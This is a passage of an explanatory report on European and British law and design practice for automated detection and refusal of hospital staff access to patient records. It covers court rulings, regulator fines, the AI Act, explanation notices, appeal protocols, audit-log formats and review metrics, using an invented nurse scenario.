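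- The person has given explicit consent. Employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so this is weak ground for a hospital.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the nurse has at least the right to give her side, to contest the decision and to have a person step in. Article 22 sets no deadline for this, so the person might not step in until the morning.

A stricter rule requires decisions based on health data to have either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A login service that checks devices and locations uses no health data, but a rule about access to co-workers' records arguably does, because it relies on the fact that the nurse's colleague is a patient. The article does not require the health data to be about the person affected by the decision, so a hospital that automatically blocked staff from their colleagues' records might need a specific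 law behind it.

### When a score counts as the decision

The woman in the SCHUFA case, whom the court calls OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores. It kept the individual factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

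The CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA had reached the score.

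A hospital that blocks every account with a high risk rating from its supplier relies on the rating at least as heavily as those banks did, but its legal position may be different. A cloud supplier often processes data on the hospital's behalf and under its instructions. In that case, the hospital is responsible for both the score and the block, and would have to get the explanation from the supplier before giving it to the nurse. If the supplier decides for itself why and how to use the data, the SCHUFA ruling could make the supplier answerable too.

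The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer who signs whatever the software proposes. If a privacy officer reports nearly everyone with a high score and considers little else, the score plays the "determining role" that concerned the court. At Nottingham, reviewers cleared most of the people who had opened the dead patients' records, so being in the log did not determine the outcome. It is harder to interpret a case where reviewers rarely disagree with the software, because the detector may be accurate and the reviewers right to agree. A hospital would have better evidence of how much its officers relied on the score if they noted what they had checked in each case.

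The nurse may get more help from the duty to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, which applies whether or not Article 22 does. The rota is personal data about her, so if nobody changed it when she moved wards, the hospital may have broken this rule, even if the refusal lasted only ten minutes. She can also demand a correction, which would stop the software from making the same mistake the next night.

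### What the hospital would have to explain

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on how much people can learn about an automated decision. A phone company had refused a woman in Austria a mobile contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets. The little it told her suggested that her credit was very good.

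The court held that she could demand a short, understandable explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the nurse that she would have scored 0.12 if the rota had placed her on the ward. Together with a list of the data the software used, that sentence would probably satisfy the ruling. A table of feature contributions is less certain to satisfy it, since many nurses would find the table about as unhelpful as the formula.

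A reason written by a language model would not meet the "actually applied" standard if it did not reflect how the model reached its decision, however convincing it sounded. The "leaked credentials" label from April 2025 would also have failed, because the software had apparently not found any leaked password.

A supplier cannot refuse to explain a decision just by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then independently weighs the supplier's interests against those of the person affected. The nurse might still never see the details.

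This right has two large gaps. First, it is tied to decisions covered by Article 22, so if a privacy officer properly reviewed the flag, the hospital may not have to explain the model. The nurse could still ask for a copy of her personal data, which probably includes her risk score because the CJEU reads the term to cover opinions and assessments about a person. Second, an organisation normally has a month to answer and can extend this by two months for complex requests. The answer might arrive in time for a disciplinary hearing, but not in time to help her give that night's medicines.

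### What patients can learn from the log

In *Pankki S* (2023), the leading case on access logs, the CJEU considered a request from J.M., who had been both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank. He learned that colleagues had opened his customer data several times in late 2013. By 2018 the bank had dismissed him, and he asked who had opened the data, when and why.

The bank gave the reason but not the names. J.M. had advised a customer who was owed money by someone who shared J.M.'s surname, and the bank had wanted to know whether J.M. was the debtor. It said the check had cleared him of any conflict of interest. J.M. seems to have doubted this explanation.

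The court decided that people are entitled to the dates and purposes of each access to their data. They can get employees' names only if the names are essential for using their rights effectively, and the organisation must also take the employees' rights into account. J.M. was covered even though the bank's staff had opened his data before the GDPR applied, because he made his request afterwards.

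A patient can therefore ask a hospital when staff opened her record and for what purpose. If the log doesn't give a reason, the hospital has to work out the purpose before it can answer. This may be the strongest legal argument in Europe for recording reasons when staff open a record. But if the patient sees only the time and the words "direct care", she may not be able to tell snooping from proper access.

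The ruling on names is based on employees following their employer's instructions, which a snooper does not do. J.M. did not claim that his colleagues had acted without authority. A patient who suspects that her former husband opened her record has a better argument than he did for needing a name. The hospital could also tell her whether her former husband opened it, without naming anyone else. If she does not believe the answer, she can complain to the data protection regulator, which can demand the full log.

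Some national practice is more generous. *Insight into personal data processing includes log files*, a legal note on Mondaq, says that people who ask for log data also learn which employee made the search, with some exceptions. The highest Dutch administrative court ruled in 2011 that a patient was in principle entitled to the names of everyone who had opened her file. In a 2020 child-protection case, a lower Dutch court decided that job titles alone were not enough. Both rulings predate *Pankki S*, so a Dutch hospital might now try to resist a request for names.

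The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation from 2025, will add a right for patients to see which health care provider or individual accessed their health data, when, and which data they saw. The information must be free, available without delay and kept for at least three years, and patients can receive it through automatic notifications. The right starts on 26 March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and on 26 March 2031 for medical images, test results and discharge reports.

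It has some important limits:

- It covers access through the official services that countries must set up for health professionals. A nurse who opens a record in her own hospital's system may not be using one of these services.
- A hospital might read "provider or individual" as allowing it to show only its own name, which would tell a patient nothing about snooping by its staff.
- The list of required information does not include the reason for access.
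- Countries may restrict the right in exceptional cases, for instance where disclosure would endanger the health professional.

The regulation also requires record software to log which person accessed the data, so hospitals will at least have the name if a regulator asks.

### When a hospital has to pay

If a hospital keeps poor access logs, it can be impossible to prove that someone snooped on a patient's records. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, heard the case of a nurse with HIV. She worked on temporary contracts in the eye clinic of a public hospital and was a patient in its infectious diseases clinic. In 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew her diagnosis. At the time, staff throughout the hospital could open patient records.

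When she asked the authorities to find out who had read her record, the hospital could not say. Its system stored only the last five consultations of a file, listed them by department rather than by person, and deleted them once the file went back to the archive. The Finnish courts rejected her claim for damages because she could not prove that anyone had opened the record improperly, and one of them ordered her to pay the other side's costs.

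The human rights court found that Finland had failed to protect her private life. It said that placing the burden of proof on her overlooked the hospital's poor record-keeping. The court held the state responsible because the hospital was public. Finland had to pay her €33,771.80, of which €8,000 was for her distress and most of the rest for legal costs. Britain is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so the case is relevant there too.

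The judges wrote that patients need protection that will "exclude any possibility of unauthorised access occurring in the first place". Taken literally, this would require a hospital to refuse everyone whose role in a patient's care it could not confirm, including the nurse in our example. Finland had objected that hospitals could not verify each request in advance because staff often need records urgently. The court also said the nurse who brought the case would have been better placed if the hospital had either limited access to those treating her or logged everyone who opened her file. Logging is compatible with open access, provided the log is complete.

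A complete log is not enough if nobody reads it. In *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the Haga hospital in The Hague €460,000. The case began when 197 employees opened the record of a Dutch celebrity. The hospital first concluded that 100 had done so improperly, then corrected this to 85. A rule that flagged everyone who opened that record would have had a precision of 43%, slightly higher than at Nottingham.

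The regulator objected to two failings. Staff could log in with only a user name and password, even though they had cards that could serve as a second proof of identity. The hospital also planned to check the logs of only six randomly chosen patients a year, although it had about 28,500 admissions and 52,000 emergency consultations in 2017. In 2018, the celebrity's record was the only one it checked without a request from a patient or employee.

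Haga replied that the checks took too long. An employee had to go through the log line by line to work out whether each person belonged to the patient's treatment team. This step took about eight hours per patient, a third to a half of the whole process, so a full check would take 16 to 24 hours and six checks a year would take at most 144 hours. Checking one in every hundred admissions would occupy three or four full-time employees. The Michigan software automates much of this matching. The regulator expected hospitals to consider technical help and said that a hospital without such software would have to organise the checks by hand.

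Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not say how many checks would be enough. It accepted Haga's plan to review every break-glass access each week, but only as a check on records opened that way. The hospital still had to look for misuse by people whose normal permissions let them open records. Reviewing every break-glass access weekly would be unrealistic where such access is as common as it was in Norway.

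The regulator also threatened Haga with a further penalty of €100,000 every two weeks, up to €300,000, if it did not improve, according to *Haga beboet voor onvoldoende interne beveiliging patientendossiers* (2019). Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, records that a court cut the original fine to €350,000 in 2021. The court agreed that Haga had broken the law but took into account the protections it already had and its improvements to logins and checks.

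A second hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, made the same mistakes, and the regulator fined it €440,000 in *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2020). OLVG automatically logged who opened which records but did not review the logs often enough, as the European Data Protection Board explains in *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records*.

These fines do not compensate patients, who can sue for damages separately. *Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier* (Oostveen and Rijsenbrij, 2023) comments on a Dutch judgment from September 2022 that held a hospital liable to a patient because an employee had read the patient's record unlawfully and because the hospital had not checked its logs properly. A hospital can improve its log checks before any unlawful access occurs.

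As with the American settlements, none of these penalties was for wrongly denying a member of staff access or wrongly accusing them. The GDPR's rules on accuracy and automated decisions are supposed to discourage such mistakes, but staff will often have to enforce those rules individually.

### Whether monitoring software is high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One high-risk category, employment, includes AI intended for decisions about promotion or dismissal and AI intended to "monitor and evaluate" how people perform and behave at work. The Act does not mention software that checks who opens patient records.

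The Act probably excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, such as one that flags everyone who shares a surname with the patient, because it covers systems that infer how to produce their output. It probably covers the Boston and Liverpool models.

There is a good argument that such models are high-risk, because opening a record is behaviour at work, the software assesses whether it looks improper, and a flag can lead to dismissal. The AI Act exempts some systems in its high-risk categories, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but never systems that profile people. It uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour, reliability or location. A risk score for an individual nurse fits that definition closely.

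The opposing argument rests on the word "intended", which refers to the purpose the supplier gives for the product. Suppliers sell these tools to protect patients and help hospitals meet their duty to review logs, not to assess whether someone is a good nurse. The Act's preamble also says that biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity and data protection should not count as high-risk, which suggests that lawmakers did not want to burden security tools. However, they wrote no such exception for the employment category, and a court could infer that they did not want one.

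The answer may differ between products. A login service checks whether an intruder is using the nurse's account, which is hardly an evaluation of her behaviour. Software that ranks employees by suspicion and sends their names to human resources is much harder to exclude from the category. A hospital that bought a security tool and then used it to evaluate staff could take on the supplier's legal duties, because it would have changed the tool's intended purpose.

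If the software is high-risk, four articles matter most to the nurse.

| Article | What it requires | What it would mean for her |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically logs events while it operates | An investigator could trace when and how it flagged her |
| 14 | The supplier designs the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override it | A privacy officer could reject the flag |
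| 26 | The hospital assigns trained overseers with the authority and support they need, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, and tells staff and their representatives before using the system at work | She would know about the monitoring, and someone would have the power to correct it |
| 86 | The hospital explains the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly harms her | She could ask why the hospital suspended her |

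The Article 12 log records what the AI system did and is separate from the hospital's audit log. The six-month minimum for keeping it is short. Nottingham began checking its own staff 20 months after the attack. By then, a hospital that had kept the system's logs for only six months could no longer have shown how the software had scored anyone.

Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR because it also covers decisions that people make based on the system's output. A nurse could use it even if a privacy officer had carefully reviewed her case. She would learn what part the software had played, although the article sets no deadline for the answer.

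Hospitals do not have to meet these requirements until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed the duties for this category from August 2026. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so the nurse probably cannot rely on it before then either.

### Britain's looser rule

British law used to prohibit significant decisions by software alone, with the same three exceptions as the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted this prohibition for most kinds of data from 5 February 2026. An organisation may now let software make such decisions if it gives the person information about the decision and lets them respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the outcome.

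A British hospital can therefore lock a nurse out automatically because of an unusual device or location, without first finding a legal exception. It still needs a lawful basis for using her data, and if the lockout affects her significantly, it must give her a way to reach a person. These safeguards apply after the decision, and the Act does not specify how quickly that person must respond.

The old restrictions largely remain for decisions based on health data and other sensitive information. Such decisions need explicit consent, or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest. A co-worker rule seems to use health data, since it depends on the colleague being a patient, so the looser rule may not cover it. A British hospital could therefore have more freedom to block the nurse's login than to block her automatically from a colleague's record.

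The Act also says that a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations have to consider how far profiling produced the result, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A manager who follows England's suspension order by signing a form for every flagged employee would have a weak claim to meaningful involvement, much weaker than that of a manager who rings the ward and checks the medicines chart.

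British courts can take account of the three CJEU rulings but do not have to follow them, because all three came after Britain left the EU's legal system. A nurse in Nottingham could still cite the SCHUFA case to argue that her score was the real decision, but she would be less certain to succeed than a nurse in Germany.

British patients still have the right to ask for their personal data, including information from access logs, but the Act confirms that an organisation need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. A hospital could hardly argue that searching its main record system's log for one patient is disproportionate. It would have a stronger case for not searching every minor system, although Nottingham found more people when it widened its search.

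## A refused request: what is explained and what is recorded

Under European and British law, a nurse may get an explanation of an automated refusal weeks later, but she needs one while the medicines are still due. Suppose the hospital uses the invented scoring model to refuse requests instead of flagging them. At 23:10 the nurse asks to open her colleague's record. Nobody has updated the rota, so she scores 0.50, which is the cut-off, and the software refuses her request.

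### Three notices about one refusal

The nurse needs to know what is wrong and what she can do about it:

> You cannot open this record yet. The staff rota does not list you on Ward 7 tonight. If the patient needs care or medicines now, choose "Urgent access" and give your reason. The record will open for one hour, and a reviewer will check the access tomorrow. If the rota is wrong, ask the nurse in charge to confirm your shift. To appeal, choose "This refusal is wrong". The night manager will reply within 15 minutes. Reference: 4471.

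The words "or medicines" matter because a routine dose is not an emergency. The hospital also has to give the night manager authority to restore access.

The reviewer has to decide whether the refusal was right:

At 23:10, the software refused a request from J. Marsh, a nurse, to open the record of a patient on Ward 7 who also works at the hospital (refusal 4471). Marsh gave her purpose as night medicines. The medicines chart showed two doses due at 23:00, but the rota, which nobody had updated since 16:00, showed no shift for her on Ward 7. The request scored 0.50 because the patient is a colleague, Ward 7 is not Marsh's usual ward, and it was night. The software refuses scores of 0.50 and above. With a shift on the rota, she would have scored 0.12. Reviewers checked 40 refusals of nurses covering other wards and found 36 of them wrong.

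The reviewer sees the score after the evidence, to reduce anchoring. The similar cases could also mislead a tired reviewer, who might approve the request because most of those were proper. It would be safer to show them only after the reviewer has checked the rota and the chart.

The patient needs something she can compare with her own memory:

> At 23:10 on Tuesday, J. Marsh, a nurse working on your ward, asked to open your record to give you your night medicines. Our software refused the request because our staff rota was out of date. The nurse in charge confirmed that J. Marsh was on shift, and J. Marsh opened your record at 23:18. We checked the request and found it proper. If nobody gave you medicines at about that time, or you have another concern, please call the privacy office.

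*Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) tested emails that tell people about a new login to their account. Users recognised their own logins but needed more help to stop malicious ones. A patient has a harder task because she is judging what somebody else did. The notice should therefore tell her what to look for and whom to call. The hospital could show her the request straight away, marked "not yet checked", and add the finding later. Otherwise, a patient in a case like Nottingham's could wait more than a year to hear that anyone had looked.

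### Sending the reason and the appeal

Software can already give different people different reasons for a decision. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets out a standard way for a record system to request an access decision from another program. The reply must contain a yes or a no, and may contain reasons. In one example, the administrator gets the number of the policy that the request failed, while the user gets "Insufficient privileges. Contact your administrator". That message would be of little use to our nurse, who needs a corrected rota.

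The reply can also ask for stronger proof of identity. If an error occurs while the program is checking a request, it refuses the request by default. A nurse refused because of a broken connection to the rota could therefore mistake the refusal for a judgment about her, unless the hospital also displays the error.

McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, a draft extension to this standard, adds a form of appeal:

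1. The decision program refuses the request but marks the refusal as open to appeal.
2. The record system sends an access request to an approval service, with an identifier or a signed token that ties it to the refusal.
3. A person or a program approves or rejects it.
4. After an approval, the record system asks for a new access decision. The approval does not open the record by itself.

The final check protects the patient if circumstances have changed. But the approval can take days, and the draft does not define how the approver finds out that a request is waiting, so urgent access has to work without approval. The nurse in charge is a sensible approver for non-urgent requests, since *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals* notes that staff who work closely with a team are often best placed to spot unusual activity. But the nurse may be friends with the person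 asking, so someone else should check a sample of the nurse's approvals.

### How much a reason gives away

Our nurse would learn from a full explanation that she was refused partly because it was night. A curious colleague who read the same explanation could come back in the morning, when the invented model would score her request at 0.38 and open the record. If the notice also showed the score, she could change one fact at a time and work out roughly how much each one affected it.

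The reason given for a refusal can also expose the patient. A message such as "This record is restricted because it contains psychiatric notes" reveals much of what the restriction was meant to hide.

In *Know Why Your Access Was Denied*, Kapadia and Sampemane (2004) studied how to give useful feedback about a refusal while controlling how much of the security policy it reveals. The system in the published version, *KNOW Why your access was denied* (2004), represents the policy as a diagram of yes-or-no conditions and uses costs to choose the feedback. A hospital could assign a low cost to "you are not on the rota" and a prohibitive one to "try again in daylight".

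Telling a nurse that she was refused because she isn't on the rota helps honest staff much more than snoopers, since nurses usually can't add themselves to it. The same goes for a missing referral or a missing confirmation from a manager. But anyone who knows which hours raise a score can wait until morning, so those hours can stay with the reviewer, along with the cut-offs and weights.

Keeping reasons secret can also weaken security. Xu and colleagues (2017) found that system administrators without adequate feedback handled user-reported refusals by trial and error, and many granted too much access. If our nurse calls an administrator at 23:15 and the administrator cannot see why the software refused her, he or she may give her access to records from every ward in the hospital, and perhaps nobody will remember to remove the extra access.

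A hospital can reduce the risk from explanations in other ways:

- Limit repeated attempts on the same record and show them to the reviewer, so that probing the model becomes evidence in itself.
- Publish the general rules, including that opening a colleague's record may lead to a check, but keep the exact cut-offs private.
- Choose some accesses for review at random. As in the Vanderbilt games, this still deters people who know how the system works.
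- Give the full explanation later, once the review is over.

None of these removes the conflict completely. If the hospital uses the score against the nurse at a disciplinary hearing, she needs the inputs and the cut-off to defend herself, even if a future snooper could learn from them.

### What the log must hold

To check the refusal later, an investigator needs to know what information the software had at 23:10. The table lists the necessary fields and compares them with two formats for health-record logs. One is ISO's *Health informatics* (2026), a draft of the next edition of ISO 27789, the international standard for audit trails. The other is FHIR AuditEvent, which HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* defines for exchanging log entries between health systems.

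| Field | For the nurse's refusal | ISO 27789 draft | FHIR AuditEvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User or software agent | J. Marsh | Required | Required |
| Patient | Patient's identifier | Required | Optional |
| Time | 23:10 | Required | Required |
| Stated purpose | Night medicines | Optional | Optional |
| Inputs | Colleague, other ward, night, no shift on rota | Missing | Missing |
| Model version | Version 3.2 | Missing | Missing |
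| Score | 0.50 | Missing | Missing |
| Threshold | 0.50 | Missing | Missing |
| Outcome | Refused | Optional | Optional |
| Override | None | No separate field | Event code |
| Reviewer | Night manager | Missing | Missing |
| Final finding | Proper request, wrong refusal | Missing | Missing |

"Missing" means that the format has no named field. Both formats have general-purpose fields for extra detail, so a hospital could put the score there, but another hospital's software might not be able to interpret the number.

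The gaps in the ISO draft partly reflect its scope. It covers people reading, changing or searching for health information, but not logins or security alerts, so it excludes a lockout by the identity service. The refusal of our nurse's request may also fall outside the scope, because the draft defines access as creating, reading, updating or deleting data, and she did none of these. The draft also requires the trail to show the user's role, but its general list of fields marks the role as optional. Voting on the draft closed in June 2026, and ISO expects to publish the standard in October 2027.

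FHIR AuditEvent fits refusals better, because HL7 lists access control decisions among the events to log. An entry can name several participants, such as the nurse and an AI agent working for her. It can also link to the order behind the access, such as a prescription, so a reviewer wouldn't have to search for the reason. The current version is not meant for patients to read directly, though hospitals can make reports from it. In its draft of the next version, HL7 says the entries may inform patients about the use of their data, with some details masked.

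*Authorization Decision Log 1.0.0* (Hofman, van der Meer and Trimpe, 2026) comes closest to recording the missing inputs. It is a Dutch standard for logging decisions to allow or refuse requests between computer systems. According to Logius, the government agency that publishes it, each entry records the decision, the policies in force, the other information used and the configuration of the decision program. An earlier version has no named field for a reviewer or a later finding, so a hospital would have to add those.

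Logius distinguishes between reconstructing a decision (recovering everything that affected it) and replaying it (running the decision program again on those inputs). Suppose an investigator replays our nurse's request the next day, after someone has corrected the rota. She now scores 0.12, and it looks as if the software could never have refused her. The log must therefore identify the rota as it stood at 23:10, and the hospital must keep that version. Replaying the decision also requires the old model. If a cloud supplier has since replaced it, the investigator can reconstruct the inputs but cannot replay the decision.

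### Making changes to the log visible

A complete log is poor evidence if an administrator can quietly edit it. A common protection is to chain the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

A simplified example shows why this works. Each entry is a number, and the fingerprint starts at zero. To get the next fingerprint, we multiply the previous one by three, add the new entry and keep the last two digits.

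| Entry | Original fingerprint | After someone changes entry 2 to 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2: 52 | 94 | 93 |
| 3: 30 | 12 | 09 |

Changing the second entry also changes the third fingerprint. Someone could fool the toy version by raising entry 3 to 33, which restores the 12. Designers of real hash functions such as SHA-256 aim to make such substitutes impractical to find.

An administrator who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. To prevent this, the hospital can send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every hour. The administrator could then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without causing a mismatch. The outside body learns nothing about patients, because it receives only the fingerprint.

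Ullah, He and colleagues (2024) go further in *Blockchain-enabled EHR access auditing* by using a blockchain, in which several computers hold copies of the chain. Their prototype logs failed requests as well as successful ones, with reasons such as an invalid purpose. They designed it for researchers who ask patients for their records, so it is weak evidence about how well a blockchain would work on a busy ward. A hospital that only wants to detect editing could probably manage with the hourly fingerprint.

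Neither method can show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a colleague had borrowed our nurse's login, the chain would preserve the wrong name. It also would not have revealed the 50 people Nottingham missed in its first search.

The chain also prevents reviewers from adding the final finding to the original entry, so they have to create a new entry that refers to it. This is better than editing the original, because an investigator can see that the software refused the request at 23:10 and that a person overturned the refusal at 23:18.

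### Joining logs from several organisations

Our nurse logged in through a cloud supplier at 19:30 and asked for the record at 23:10. If a regional service holds the record, three organisations each log part of what happened. The supplier may identify her by an email address, the hospital by a staff number and the regional service by a professional registration number. If the regional service's clock runs ten minutes slow and she opens the record at 23:18, its log will show her opening it at 23:08, two minutes before the refusal in the hospital's log.

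A shared request number solves part of this problem. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, guidance on using FHIR log entries, recommends recording such a number where one exists, so that an investigator can match the entries from the system that asked and the system that answered. HL7 expects several systems to log the same event and treats conflicting entries as a possible sign of trouble. But a request number created at 23:10 does not lead back to the login at 19:30, so the logs also need an identifier from the login itself.

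IHE describes a short entry that keeps this identifier and leaves the other login details with the identity service, and a longer entry that copies most of those details. The short entry holds less personal data but is useful only while the hospital can still look up the rest. If the supplier deletes its logs after a month, a hospital that starts investigating 20 months later needs the longer entry.

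Copying too much into the log is also dangerous. When a system cannot read the contents of a login token, IHE advises keeping no more than the token's last 32 characters. Microsoft's false alarm in April 2025 began after the company logged whole tokens.

Trimpe, in *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*, recommends adding request identifiers to access checks and allows an identifier for the algorithm involved, but the algorithm's identifier should not leave the organisation. A regional investigator could then trace the nurse's request but would have to ask the hospital which model had scored it.

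### What a hospital can measure

If the log includes the reviewer's finding, a hospital can calculate the precision of its flags, which is the share that turn out to be improper accesses. It should review a random sample, because officers who pick the most suspicious cases will make the detector look better than it is. The sample also has to be large. If officers review 300 random flags and find three improper accesses, the estimate is 1%, but the true precision could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%. The hospital should separately count cases that nobody could settle, perhaps because the employee left.

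The equivalent for refusals is the share that reviewers overturn. If the hospital reviews only appeals, it will miss every case where a nurse telephoned the day shift instead of appealing, so it needs a random sample of refusals too. It should also compare this share across staff groups. In this invented month, reviewers checked every refusal.

| | Nurses on their usual ward | Nurses covering another ward | All |
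|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Refusals | 180 | 300 | 480 |
| Refusals overturned | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Share of refusals overturned | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong refusals per 1,000 requests | 1 | 27 | 3.6 |

Nurses covering another ward face wrong refusals 27 times as often as the others, a difference that can't be seen in the overall rate of 3.6 per 1,000. The hospital also needs to compare how often different groups of staff are flagged. For example, a same-surname rule will flag staff with common local surnames more often, however well they behave. To find differences between ethnic groups, the hospital would have to join the log to personnel data, which is itself sensitive and should be open to very few people.

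The hospital should measure both the time until the nurse gets the record and the time until someone reaches a finding. For the same refusal, the first might be eight minutes and the second three weeks. The hospital should also report how long unfinished cases have been open. If it closes eight cases within a day each and leaves two open for two months, the average for closed cases is one day, which leaves out the two people still waiting.

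These figures all depend on the reviewers being right, so a second officer should check some cases without seeing the first officer's finding. The percentage of cases on which they agree is misleading when most flags are false. Suppose two officers review the same 100 flags, each upholds five, and they agree on 94. Officers who each upheld five at random would agree on about 90.5. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (94 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect. Both officers found snooping in only two of the eight cases where at least one did, so for the other six employees the outcome would have depended on which officer reviewed the case.
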